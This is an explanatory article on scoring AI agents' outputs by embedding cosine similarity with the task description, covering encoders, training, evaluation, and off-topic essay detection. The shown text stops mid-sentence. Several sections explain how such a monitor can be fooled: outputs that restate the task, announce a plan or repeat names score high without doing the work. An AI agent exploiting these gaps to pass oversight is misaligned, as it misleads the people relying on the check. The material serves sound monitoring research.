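# Embedding similarity between an agent's output and its task description as a relevance signal

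## How is an agent's output compared with its task description?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, often calling tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company database. People who run agents want to know whether each output relates to the user's request, but they cannot read every output. One automatic test that takes little compute converts the task description and the output into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measures the angle between them. A small angle gives a score near 1, which is commonly taken as a sign that the output is relevant. Search engines use the same comparison to match queries with documents.

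### From two texts to one score

Software first splits each text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The encoder, the model that turns a text into one vector, then gives each token its own vector. That vector depends on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

The next step, pooling, merges the token vectors into one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe pooling as a weighted sum in their survey of the field, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*. In mean pooling every token has the same weight, so three tokens with the vectors (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) average to (2, 1, 0). Other encoders put all the weight on the first token. Encoders built from text-generating models usually put it all on the last token, because in those models only the last token's vector is computed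 from the whole text.

The result is called a sentence embedding, even when the text is longer than a sentence. Real embeddings have many more than three numbers. Those from all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used open encoder, have 768, and those from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large have 3,072. An encoder reads only up to a fixed number of tokens, which is 512 for many older encoders.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings a and b,

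cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the task has the embedding (2, 1, 0) and an output has (1, 2, 0). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, both vectors have length √5, and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. An output at (0, 1, 2) shares only its middle entry with the task, and its cosine is 1/5 = 0.2. Doubling the first output to (2, 4, 0) doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction alike, so the score stays at 0.8. Only direction counts. The possible range runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

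The check compares the cosine similarity with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it passes an output that scores 0.8 and flags one that scores 0.2. The right threshold depends partly on the encoder. Some encoders concentrate their embeddings in a few directions (anisotropy), so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity.

Some systems instead report drift, the distance from a starting point. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a framework for simulating conversations between language models, define drift as 1 − cosine, which runs from 0 to 2. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on safeguards for self-improving AI systems, halves that figure to keep it between 0 and 1. An output with a cosine of 0.2 therefore has a drift of 0.8 in *SPASM* and 0.4 in *SAHOO*, and a threshold copied from one system to the other would be wrong by a factor of two.

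### What training teaches an encoder

Developers usually build an encoder from a general language model and train it further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a title and the article beneath it, or a description and the matching code. The method is called contrastive training. For each pair, the procedure computes the cosine s⁺ of the two matched texts, and the cosines s₁⁻, s₂⁻ and so on of the first text with others that do not belong to it (the negatives). It then adjusts the encoder to reduce

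loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. With τ = 0.1, a matched pair at 0.8 and a single negative at 0.2, the fraction is about 0.998 and the loss is almost zero. If the two cosines are swapped, the loss rises to about 6, and the resulting training updates pull the matched texts together and push the negative away.

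Most negatives take no extra work to collect. Training handles pairs in batches, and in the common version described in *GRACE* (2025), the negatives for one query are the documents that belong to the other queries in the batch. Batches can be very large; Zhang and colleagues cite an encoder family trained with 32,768 pairs at a time. Developers often add "hard" negatives as well, which are texts close to the query that don't match it. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) still uses this approach, with the same loss and both kinds of negative.

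When an encoder is trained using other documents in the batch as negatives, those documents are usually about different subjects, so the encoder can reduce the loss considerably just by separating subjects. Wrong answers to the same question seldom appear among the negatives unless someone adds them. The cosine similarity between an agent's output and its task description is therefore likely to depend more on the output's subject than on whether it is correct, though how much more needs to be measured for each encoder.

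### Which texts get compared

The formula accepts any two texts, and published results come from several different pairings.

A relevance check on an agent compares the embedding of its output with that of its task description. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, using short texts written by language models of modest size. They gave the models 100 generic prompts such as "Tell a story", while steering many of them towards an unrelated subject such as carrots or skating. They then measured the cosine similarity between each prompt and the resulting text. A language model acting as a judge rated from 0 to 2 how closely the text related to the prompt. The mean cosine similarity was 0.15 for texts rated 0, 0.34 for those rated 1 and 0.50 for those rated 2. A passage about roller skating, written in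 reply to "Narrate a conflict", scored 0.04.

So the score follows the subject, but the groups overlap a good deal, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.19. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between cosine similarity and rating, but it calculated this from averages over many texts, which removes much of the noise present when checking a single output. The prompts were also only a few words long, far shorter than many agent tasks.

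Zhang and colleagues distinguish similarity tasks, in which the two texts play the same role, from relevance tasks, in which one text serves the other. Finding duplicate questions is a similarity task, while matching passages to a query is a relevance task. Comparing an agent's output with its task description is also a relevance task, since the output serves the description and need not resemble it. A good bug fix, for example, may look nothing like the sentence that requested it. But cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so any information about which text should serve the other has to come from the encoder's training or from instructions supplied with the text.

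Comparing an output with a reference answer can be a better test of correctness than comparing it with the task description. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026) scores a model's written predictions against known correct answers. However, someone has to supply the reference first, and an agent's task may have many good answers. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* that two runs can both satisfy a task while differing in the order of their steps or in the tools they call. An output far from the single reference may therefore still be acceptable.

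A third pairing compares the output with source documents, for example a summary with the contract it summarises. A low score may suggest that the summary doesn't reflect the contract's content, but a high score doesn't establish that the user wanted a summary.

Some work compares instructions with other instructions. *OpenMobile-2* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, did this to look for overlap between training goals and test instructions. Of 7,718 training goals, 86 had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with at least one instruction in the AndroidWorld benchmark. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to find past tasks similar to the current one. It embeds the instruction and the start of the agent's first observation together as the task description, so that tasks with the same wording but different starting states get different embeddings.

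*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compares two instructions instead of comparing an output with its task. A model infers from the response what instruction produced it, and the method compares this inferred instruction with the real one. A simple count of shared words worked better for this comparison than the cosine of embeddings. The paper suggests this is partly because losing or altering a few key words can change an instruction substantially.

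Drift measures often compare outputs with each other. Luo and Laban ask a simulated character the same questions before and during a conversation, and compare the answers. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) let two models reply to each other for 25 turns, and 35 of 50 conversations fell into repetition. The cosine similarity between consecutive outputs showed this more clearly than their other measures. But a threshold that suits replies in one conversation, which are alike in form and length, may be useless for comparing a one-line task with a long code change.

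### Relevance, correctness and completion

An output is relevant if it is about the same subject as the task, correct if what it says or does is right, and complete if the agent has done all the work the task requires. An output can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

Suppose the task is "fix the login timeout bug and add a test". Users should stay logged in for 30 minutes, but the code treats the 30 as seconds. Five agents return the following.

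| Output | Relevant? | Correct? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working fix:** multiplies the timeout by 60 and adds a test that a session lasts 30 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Wrong fix:** multiplies the timeout by 1,000, so that sessions last over eight hours, and adds a test that checks only that a user can log in | Yes | No | No |
| **Plan:** "I will find the code that sets the login timeout, correct it and then add a test." | Yes | Sensible as far as it goes | No |
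| **Restatement:** "The task is to fix the login timeout bug and add a test." | Yes | True, but adds nothing | No |
| **Unrelated text:** a recipe for lentil soup | No | Perhaps, as a recipe | No |

A perfect relevance detector would flag only the soup. The working fix and the wrong one differ in one number and in what their tests check. The restatement contains the whole task word for word and might well score highest. Macocco and colleagues saw a mild form of this when one model, asked to "Tell a secret", replied that it had no secrets to share. The paper gives this as an example of a refusal that the judge rates low but that has a high cosine similarity because it repeats the instruction.

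Research on agents also distinguishes working on a task from completing it. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts an action as aligned with the user's request if, among other conditions, it is a genuine attempt to advance the task, even if the attempt fails. Judging completion usually requires different evidence. El Hamraoui and colleagues treat a task as done when the run is equivalent to a valid one, which includes leaving outside systems in the right final state, regardless of what the agent wrote during the run.

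*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task that shows why. The agent had to deposit a $25 cheque and then close the customer's account. It left the amount out of the deposit call, the deposit failed, and the agent kept repeating the faulty call. All the calls concerned the right cheque, but the account stayed open.

### How to tell whether a check works

To test a similarity check, someone first has to label a set of outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. Here are invented similarity scores for eight labeled outputs.

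| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.48 |
| Unacceptable | 0.75, 0.52, 0.33, 0.10 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Four acceptable and four unacceptable outputs make 16 pairs. The acceptable output at 0.82 scores higher than all four unacceptable ones, those at 0.71 and 0.64 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.48 scores higher than two. The acceptable output therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that every acceptable output scored above every unacceptable one, and 0 would mean the reverse.

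The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that a check flags. It depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank acceptable outputs above unacceptable ones. A threshold of 0.60 catches three of the four unacceptable outputs and flags one in four acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 catches all four unacceptable outputs but increases the false alarm rate to 75%.

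Both figures also depend on what the labels mean. In the login example, four of the five outputs are relevant but only one completes the task. The same scores could give a good AUROC if the labels mark relevance and a poor one if they mark completion.

Wang (2026) reports AUROC for *Nautilus Compass*, a tool for coding assistants that compares each user prompt with short "anchor" sentences describing good and bad working habits. When the anchors were abstract maxims, AUROC on 100 synthetic prompts was 0.51, no better than chance. Rewriting them as concrete first-person sentences, with no other change, raised it to 0.79, and further changes raised it to 0.92. On real sessions labelled by an independent LLM judge, it was 0.83. These figures do not carry over to comparing an agent's output with its task description, because the tool compares a different pair of texts. However, the rise from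 0.51 to 0.79 shows that the wording of one of the two texts can greatly affect the result.

### Why people use it

Embedding similarity is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. A system can embed the task once and store the result, so each output then needs only one pass through the encoder and a little arithmetic. Macocco and colleagues turned to such measures because they found LLM judges reliable only when the judging model was very large, and therefore expensive. The check also needs no reference answer, which most real tasks lack, and it can run on every output, or on every step while the agent is still working.

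*AgentTether*, which diagnoses failed agent runs and supervises the next attempt, works in this last way. It embeds the current action and the "active intent", which is the original goal plus any guidance from the earlier failure, and scores how dissimilar the two are. The dissimilarity limit is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 by default and 0.55 for actions that only gather information. If dissimilarity means 1 − cosine, a destructive action needs a cosine of at least 0.65 to pass. An LLM verifier confirms the high-risk cases before the system intervenes. With this supervision, the share of initially failed tasks that the system repaired rose from 60% to 69%, but the embedding comparison is only one of four signals behind that gain.

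Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose*, check cosine similarity when one agent hands work to another. Their system picks a statistical method for a scientific problem and then writes code to run it. One of the checks tests whether the code still matches the chosen method.

According to hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), cosine similarity and other generic metrics are not useful for judging outputs in most applications, though they can be useful in search. The page recommends pass-or-fail tests for the errors that a particular product makes. Its example is an assistant for estate agents that suggests viewings which are not available. Such a suggestion is entirely on topic, so catching the error requires checking the calendar.

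## What in the two texts raises or lowers the score?

### Why training favours the subject

Most negatives in contrastive training are about other subjects, so once an encoder has learned to separate subjects, further training can reduce the loss only slightly. Suppose the temperature is 0.05, a query and its matching passage have a cosine of 0.6, and the batch holds 1,000 negatives on other subjects, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the query. The loss is then −ln(e¹² / (e¹² + 1,000e²)), or about 0.04. The encoder might also give 0.6 to a passage that answers the same query wrongly, but this doesn't affect the loss if that passage isn't in the batch. If developers add it, the loss rises to 0.72, and training starts to separate the wrong answer from the right one.

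People who train encoders report the same thing. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), a technical report on small search models, says that with random negatives alone the task "becomes trivial", because unrelated texts soon score very low and stop contributing to learning. A survey, *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), describes random negatives as mostly easy and says that passages paired with other queries often become too easy as training goes on.

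Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are texts that nearly match the query but are treated as wrong answers in training. Many encoders have been trained this way and their scores still follow the subject, which is a problem for this explanation. This may be partly because of how developers choose the hard negatives. They usually take passages that a search system ranks high for the query but that nobody has marked as a match. Some of these passages do answer the query, as *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) warns, and training on them would push good answers away from the query. Some methods therefore avoid the closest candidates, which probably also removes texts that differ from a right answer in one decisive detail.

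Near misses written by a language model can't simply replace mined ones. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that generated negatives had a higher cosine with the query than mined ones, but the encoder soon learned to reject them, while the mined ones stayed hard throughout training. Typical faults of the generated texts were generic background, drift off topic and deliberate vagueness.

### Training on near misses about the same subject

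If easy negatives cause the focus on subject, then negatives on the same subject should weaken it. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested this in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, using arguments for and against various claims. Each query combined a claim with an instruction, such as to find supporting arguments. A good result had to address the right claim and take the requested side. The query and the retrieved argument are fairly similar to a task description and an output, since the argument has to satisfy an instruction.

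The best of the three encoders tested was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, released in 2025. Before any extra training, 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. After training with only such arguments as negatives, the share was 2% on held-out data.

They also deleted the query's words one at a time and recorded how far the cosine moved. In the original encoder, the words of the claim accounted for about 75% of the total movement, though claims may contain more words than instructions do. Deleting a stance word such as "supporting" raised the cosine with a wrong-side argument by only 0.036 on average before training and by 0.238 after.

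The choice of negatives therefore changes what the score responds to. But the encoder also became worse at recognising the subject, which Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. On one validation set, arguments on the right side of a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9% of the results. A mixture of negatives, some on the wrong side, some about the wrong claim and some both, partly reversed this in Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In another encoder, Instructor-XL, wrong-side results on the evaluation set had fallen from 41.1% to 17.5%, but the mixture raised them again to 31.4%.

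Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that such trade-offs come from squeezing a sentence into one vector. If the embedding of a sentence must stay close to the embeddings of the things it mentions, x₁ and x₂, its best position is roughly their rescaled sum:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

Because the order of terms doesn't change a sum, an encoder that followed this formula exactly would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding. Real encoders follow it only approximately, and the argument is adapted from a result about encoders for images and text, so it describes a tendency to lose word order rather than an exact limit on what encoders can distinguish.

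Their experiment fits the argument. They trained four encoders on questions and passages, with and without about 24,000 extra examples in which a small edit changed a sentence's meaning. The extra examples clearly lowered the cosine for negated sentences and changed spatial relations, but lowered it less for swapped roles. Search quality on unfamiliar datasets also fell with the extra examples, by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. However, each extra example used the same sentence as both the query and its match, and that odd format may account for some of the loss.

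### Which words move the cosine: a study from 2023

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, measured how much each part of a sentence contributes to the similarity score. They generated sentences from templates that varied the subject, verb and other parts independently, then computed the cosine between every pair of sentences in a set. Two of their encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1, were trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. For comparison, they averaged the token vectors of BERT, an older language model not trained for sentence similarity.

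A regression then predicted the cosine between two sentences from the features they shared. The cosines were in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 1 means that sharing a feature raises the cosine by one standard deviation if the other features stay the same.

The first set had 256 sentences like "The cat quickly vanishes." With all-mpnet-base-v2, a shared subject raised the cosine by 2.26, a shared verb by 0.74, a shared adverb by 0.33, a shared punctuation mark by 0.24 and a shared article by 0.07. So "The cat quickly vanishes" is typically closer to "The cat slowly moves" than to "The dog quickly vanishes".

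The next set added an object, as in "The dog quickly chases the cat."

| Shared by the two sentences | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-distilroberta-v1 | Averaged BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nouns, in the same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| Both nouns, with roles swapped | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Object only | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

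With both trained encoders, having the same two nouns affected the score far more than having the same verb. Who chased whom had little effect, and swapping the roles lowered the all-mpnet-base-v2 score by only 0.13.

Sharing the main nouns still mattered more than sharing a long description in all-mpnet-base-v2. When Nikolaev and Padó attached phrases such as "whose photo was in the papers" to the subject, sharing the phrase added 1.01, against 2.14 for sharing both main nouns. In averaged BERT, the phrase outweighed the two nouns and the verb together. Training evidently led encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2 to give less weight to background detail.

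Shared nouns don't always raise the score most. In sentences like "The cat secretly sells the dog to the rat", each further shared noun added 0.90, but a shared adverb added 1.05 and a shared verb 0.93. Having the nouns in matching positions still added only 0.03. In sentences like "Abandoning the project was a big mistake", sharing the object "the project" added 1.01, while sharing a pronoun in its place added only 0.44. An agent that reports "I fixed it and it works now" may therefore score lower than one that names what it fixed.

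Nikolaev and Padó think the training data explain the pattern. Much of the data came from online discussions and question-answer pairs, where people keep mentioning the same things but say different things about them. This explanation fits the account of easy negatives, but Nikolaev and Padó did not vary the training data, so they could not test it. The sentences were short and artificial, and because the templates never used synonyms, the results can't separate the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning.

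### Newer encoders

Later work confirms that shared nouns raise the score, at least when the nouns are names. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) tested 14 encoders, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. One of their stories reads: "Alejandro gently examined the injured bird. He gave it food." A second story describes the same events in different words, but the person is called Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of the 14 encoders rated the first story as more similar to the third than to the second. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave 0.81 to the pair with the same name and 0.74 to the pair with the same plot.

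The second story also changes most of the wording, so this example does not isolate the effect of the name. In a larger test that does, Manchanda and Shivaswamy made 20 versions of each of a set of film summaries, changing only the names of people and countries. The average cosine between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 depending on the encoder, and was 0.78 for text-embedding-3-large. They count this as a bias, since the plots were identical. For an agent's task, this sensitivity to names can be useful, because a report on the wrong customer should score lower than one on the right customer. But repeating the customer's name will also tend to raise the score of a report that gets everything else wrong.

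The finding about roles needs more qualification. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on sentences such as "The snake bites the tiger", each with a paraphrase (a serpent bites the tiger) and an altered version (the tiger bites the snake). When the roles were swapped, the encoders scored the altered version at least as high as the paraphrase in about 21% of cases. So they usually scored the paraphrase higher, even when the altered version shared more words with the original.

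*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to newer encoders, including EmbeddingGemma and Jina's fifth generation. It compared a translation with its English original and with an altered English version. No encoder got every case right, and larger encoders built from text-generating models did no better than smaller ones. In both studies, software generates the altered sentences and sometimes changes more than the roles. In one *ALEE* example, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies became one about a team forcing dark matter to darken. An encoder can reject such a sentence without tracking who did what, so these tests may overstate sensitivity to roles.

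Neither study repeats the 2023 regression, so it is unclear whether nouns outweigh verbs by the same margin in current encoders. Together, the two studies and the results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B suggest that the subject still affects the cosine most, and that other differences in meaning change it by smaller and less predictable amounts.

### Information that the cosine does not reveal

An embedding can contain information about roles even if the similarity score is not very sensitive to them. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, examined whether embeddings that lie close together are also useful for the same things. They used four BERT-family language models to compute three embeddings of each sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of one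 random token.

They first measured the cosines between the three embeddings on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. Then they trained simple classifiers on each kind of embedding for 216 tasks on grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. In Electra and DeBERTa, the cosine between the averaged embedding and the special token's embedding was near 0, yet classifiers did about equally well with either. In RoBERTa, all three embeddings were close together, but the classifiers' results differed widely depending on which embedding they used.

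A further experiment used 4,004 sentences with 14 phrase patterns. In BERT and Electra, a system that had learned to detect the pattern from one kind of embedding could also detect it from the others. Nastase and Merlo conclude that this information is encoded in weighted combinations of many entries. A trained classifier can find the right weights, whereas cosine similarity weights every entry equally.

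The result applies only indirectly to the similarity check. The study compared different embeddings of the same sentence, while the check compares two texts using one embedding method. The study also didn't test encoders trained for similarity. Still, the result suggests that a small classifier that takes the embeddings as input could detect differences that cosine similarity misses.

### The Proxy Presumption

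Researchers often use cosine similarity to measure things much harder to define than relevance, such as the novelty of a scientific paper. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to using a convenient geometric quantity this way without checking that it measures the intended concept. They argue that an embedding mixes the intended property with others, such as topic, style and length.

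They make the point with an idealised embedding whose entries fall into two groups: c for the intended property and z for everything else. The cosine of two texts is then

cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / ( √(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²) )

Suppose that in both texts c, the part of the embedding that encodes the intended property, has length 1, and z, the part that encodes everything else, has length 3. If the texts are opposites in the intended property but agree on everything else, the cosine is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. If they agree on the intended property but their z parts are unrelated, it is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. Even when c and z are perfectly separated, the score depends mostly on the larger part.

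Whether a property of the texts is one the score should measure or a nuisance depends on how the score is used. To judge relevance, the score should measure the subject, and length, style and repeated wording are nuisances. If the score is used to judge correctness, the subject is also a nuisance, and probably the largest one.

Li and colleagues also prove that training on unlabelled text cannot by itself isolate the intended property, because a rotated set of hidden factors would explain the same texts equally well. The proof does not strictly cover contrastive encoders, which learn from matched pairs, but a matched pair indicates only that two texts belong together, not which of their shared properties matters.

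The proposed remedy, the Construct Validity Protocol, has three phases. In the first, developers define the property, list the nuisances and collect examples that are clearly high, clearly low or borderline. Experts then check how the measure ranks these examples and which features seem to drive the ranking. In the second phase, developers redesign the measure to reduce the effect of the nuisances, for instance by extracting only the relevant passages, masking names or subtracting the score of a neutral rewrite. For an agent, they could remove any restatement of the task from the output before embedding it.

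The third phase consists of five tests. For a check on relevance, they might look like this.

| Test | Application to agent outputs |
|---|---|
| Stability | Recompute the scores with a related encoder, another pooling method or slightly edited text, and see whether they agree |
| Independent measure | Have people rate relevance by a written rubric, and compare their ratings with the scores |
| Nuisances | Try to predict the score from length, format and lexical overlap alone; then see whether the score helps to predict human labels beyond what those features can do |
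| Known groups | Confirm that clearly relevant outputs score higher than clearly irrelevant ones |
| Outcomes | See whether the score predicts something that relevance should affect, such as users rejecting an output as off-topic |

Li and colleagues regard stability as a precondition and the test on nuisances as the most informative. They tried both on short comments labelled for gratitude, using a classifier's output as the score instead of a cosine. Eight variants of the method agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). Features based on the comments' vocabulary, meant to represent topic, explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained 2%. Adding the score to all these features raised AUROC from 0.966 to 0.983.

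The 78% is hard to interpret because words like "thanks" are both vocabulary features and the way people express gratitude. Lexical overlap poses the same problem for relevance. The overlap is misleading when an agent merely repeats the task, but a good answer also uses many of the task's words.

Li and colleagues argue that a score which correlates with human labels still needs further validation, because a nuisance can produce the correlation, as when both a toxicity detector and its human raters react to dialect. Correlation may be enough for a check used only on the kind of output its developers tested, but relying on it becomes risky when the outputs change. For example, if a new model starts every reply by restating the task, scores will probably rise without any gain in relevance.

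### Predictions for the login bug

We can use the findings above to predict the likely order of the five outputs for "fix the login timeout bug and add a test", but nobody has measured it.

The restatement should score highest because its twelve distinct words include all nine of the task's, for a token Jaccard of 0.75, and its nouns keep the same roles. The plan should come second. Its Jaccard is only 0.39, but it mentions the login timeout and the test and describes the same actions in similar words.

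The two fixes should come next, with similar scores. Those scores depend on whether the check embeds a message describing the change or the code itself. A short message would share several nouns with the task and might score near the plan. The code may share few words with the task, and its score would then depend on whether the encoder had trained on pairs of descriptions and code. Either way, the difference between multiplying by 60 and multiplying by 1,000 is a single number, and averaging over a long output would dilute it further. The wrong fix could score slightly higher, because its test is about logging in, while the working fix's test is about how long a session lasts.

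The soup recipe should score far below the rest, so a threshold between its score and those of the fixes would flag only the recipe. Raising the threshold enough to flag the wrong fix would probably flag the working fix too and still let the plan and the restatement pass.

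## How well does the score pick out off-topic text?

A similarity check should work best on outputs like the soup recipe, which has nothing to do with its task. Companies that grade essays by computer have dealt with off-topic text for decades, since a student may paste in the wrong essay, or memorise a good one and submit it whatever the question. Their problem is closely comparable because an essay prompt describes what the essay should be about, as a task description does for an agent's output.

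### Essays and their prompts

Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, built a detector that needs only the text of the essay questions. They built it for Criterion, a commercial essay-grading service. Criterion's existing detector needed 200–300 graded essays for each question, so it couldn't be used when a teacher wrote a new question.

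It used no encoder. Each vector had one entry per word, with a weight known as tf-idf:

weight = (1 + log tf) × log(D / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, D is the number of documents in a large collection, and df is the number of those documents that contain the word. With natural logarithms and a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs twice in an essay has a weight of 15.6 if 100 documents contain it and 1.2 if half of them do. The cosine of two such vectors measures how much the words of the two texts overlap, with rare words counting most.

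A fixed threshold did not work, because the cosine between an essay and its own prompt varied too much from case to case. Higgins and colleagues instead compared each essay with the target prompt and 34 others, and accepted it if the target was among the ten most similar prompts. On 8,000 school essays, this method had a false alarm rate of 6.8% and missed 22.9% of the off-topic essays. A detector trained on graded essays for each prompt had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 28.2%.

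The 22.9% miss rate is weak evidence that the cosine works, because it depends largely on the choice of ten as the cutoff. The off-topic essays were ordinary essays written for another prompt, which was not among the 35. By chance alone, the target prompt would reach the top ten for 10/35 of them, or 29%. The stronger evidence is that the right prompt reached the top ten for 93% of on-topic essays.

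Some students who aren't trying copy out the prompt, while others write to the examiner ("Dear Computer!"). The cosine with the prompt tends to be high for the copied prompts and low for the letters. A classifier that could flag both extremes had false alarm rates of 9–15% and missed 14–39% of these essays when the cosine was its only input. Adding features such as length, variety of vocabulary and words like "hello" reduced false alarms to 1–6%, but the classifier still missed 13–37%. An agent that restates its task is much like a student who copies the prompt.

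In *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts* (2010), Louis and Higgins tested the same method on prompts of different lengths. They compared each essay with its target prompt and nine others, and accepted it only if the target was the most similar.

| Average content words in prompt | Writers | On-topic essays flagged | Off-topic essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 | English learners | 0.7% | 11.8% |
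| 60 | Graduate school applicants | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| 13 | Graduate school applicants | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| 9 | English learners | 9.7% | 11.1% |

The miss rates are again close to chance, which is 10% with ten prompts. False alarms are much more common with short prompts, because these give an essay fewer words to match. Spelling mistakes make false alarms even more common for learners.

To help with short prompts, Louis and Higgins added related words, such as "friendliness", "amiable" and "smile" for "friendly". Each original word counted 20 times as much as an added one. For learners' essays, the best combination of added words reduced false alarms from 9.7% to 6.0%, and also correcting the essays' spelling reduced them to 4.7%. Miss rates barely changed. A modern encoder does something similar without a word list, since training gives words like "friendly" and "amiable" similar vectors.

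Results also vary widely from one prompt to another. Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, reran the 2010 method on a public set of school essays with eight prompts. Its F1 ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged essays that are off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic essays flagged). On the worst prompt, about four in five flagged essays were on topic. Their own detector scored between 0.78 and 0.97, but it needed hundreds of on-topic training essays for each prompt. That may be practical for a task an agent repeats every day, but not for a one-off request.

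### Long and short task descriptions

In *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays*, Rei and Cummins (2016) compared word overlap with embeddings. They used each method to match single sentences from learners' essays to the prompt the essay answered, usually by choosing the prompt with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence. One dataset had 30,899 sentences and 60 detailed prompts, averaging 107 words, which described a situation or listed points to mention. The other had 20,883 sentences and 13 prompts, averaging 19 words, which invited open discussion.

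| Method | Correct, long prompts | Correct, short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Always the most common prompt | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Word overlap (tf-idf) | 37.2% | 32.3% |
| Sum of word vectors | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| Sum weighted by rarity of words | 22.7% | 40.7% |
| Sum with learned word weights | 24.2% | 51.5% |
| Word overlap and learned weights combined | 32.6% | 49.8% |

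The learned weights came from a simple form of contrastive training. The word vectors stayed fixed, and training adjusted one weight per word so that a sentence had a higher cosine similarity with a nearby sentence than with a random one. Words such as "the" and "which" got low weights, while "film" and "studio" got high ones.

Word overlap worked better on long prompts because they contained names and keywords that students were expected to use. Embeddings capture such details less precisely, and the method also averaged the vectors of all the sentences in a long prompt. Short prompts contain few words to repeat, so similarity in meaning matters more. One short prompt asked whether university degrees prepare students for real life. A sentence about having to study subjects outside one's specialism scored 0.38, and one about waiting anxiously for results scored 0.09, though neither contained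 a meaningful keyword from the prompt.

A long task description full of file names, customer numbers and error messages resembles the long prompts, so a check on such tasks should probably measure word overlap as well as embedding similarity. For a one-line request like "write something about our new office", embedding similarity is likely to be more useful. The combined method came second on both sets, so it is a reasonable default when task descriptions vary in length.

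The numbers probably don't carry over. The word vectors of 2016 ignored context, and current encoders should do better. Matching one sentence is also harder than matching a whole output, because many sentences in a good essay don't mention its subject. The two sets differed in the number and style of their prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Working back from the answer to the question

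Ragas is an open-source toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages related to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Ragas compares questions with other questions because a good answer may not look much like its question.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, define answer relevance in three steps. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. An encoder embeds these questions and the original question q. The measure is then the average cosine:

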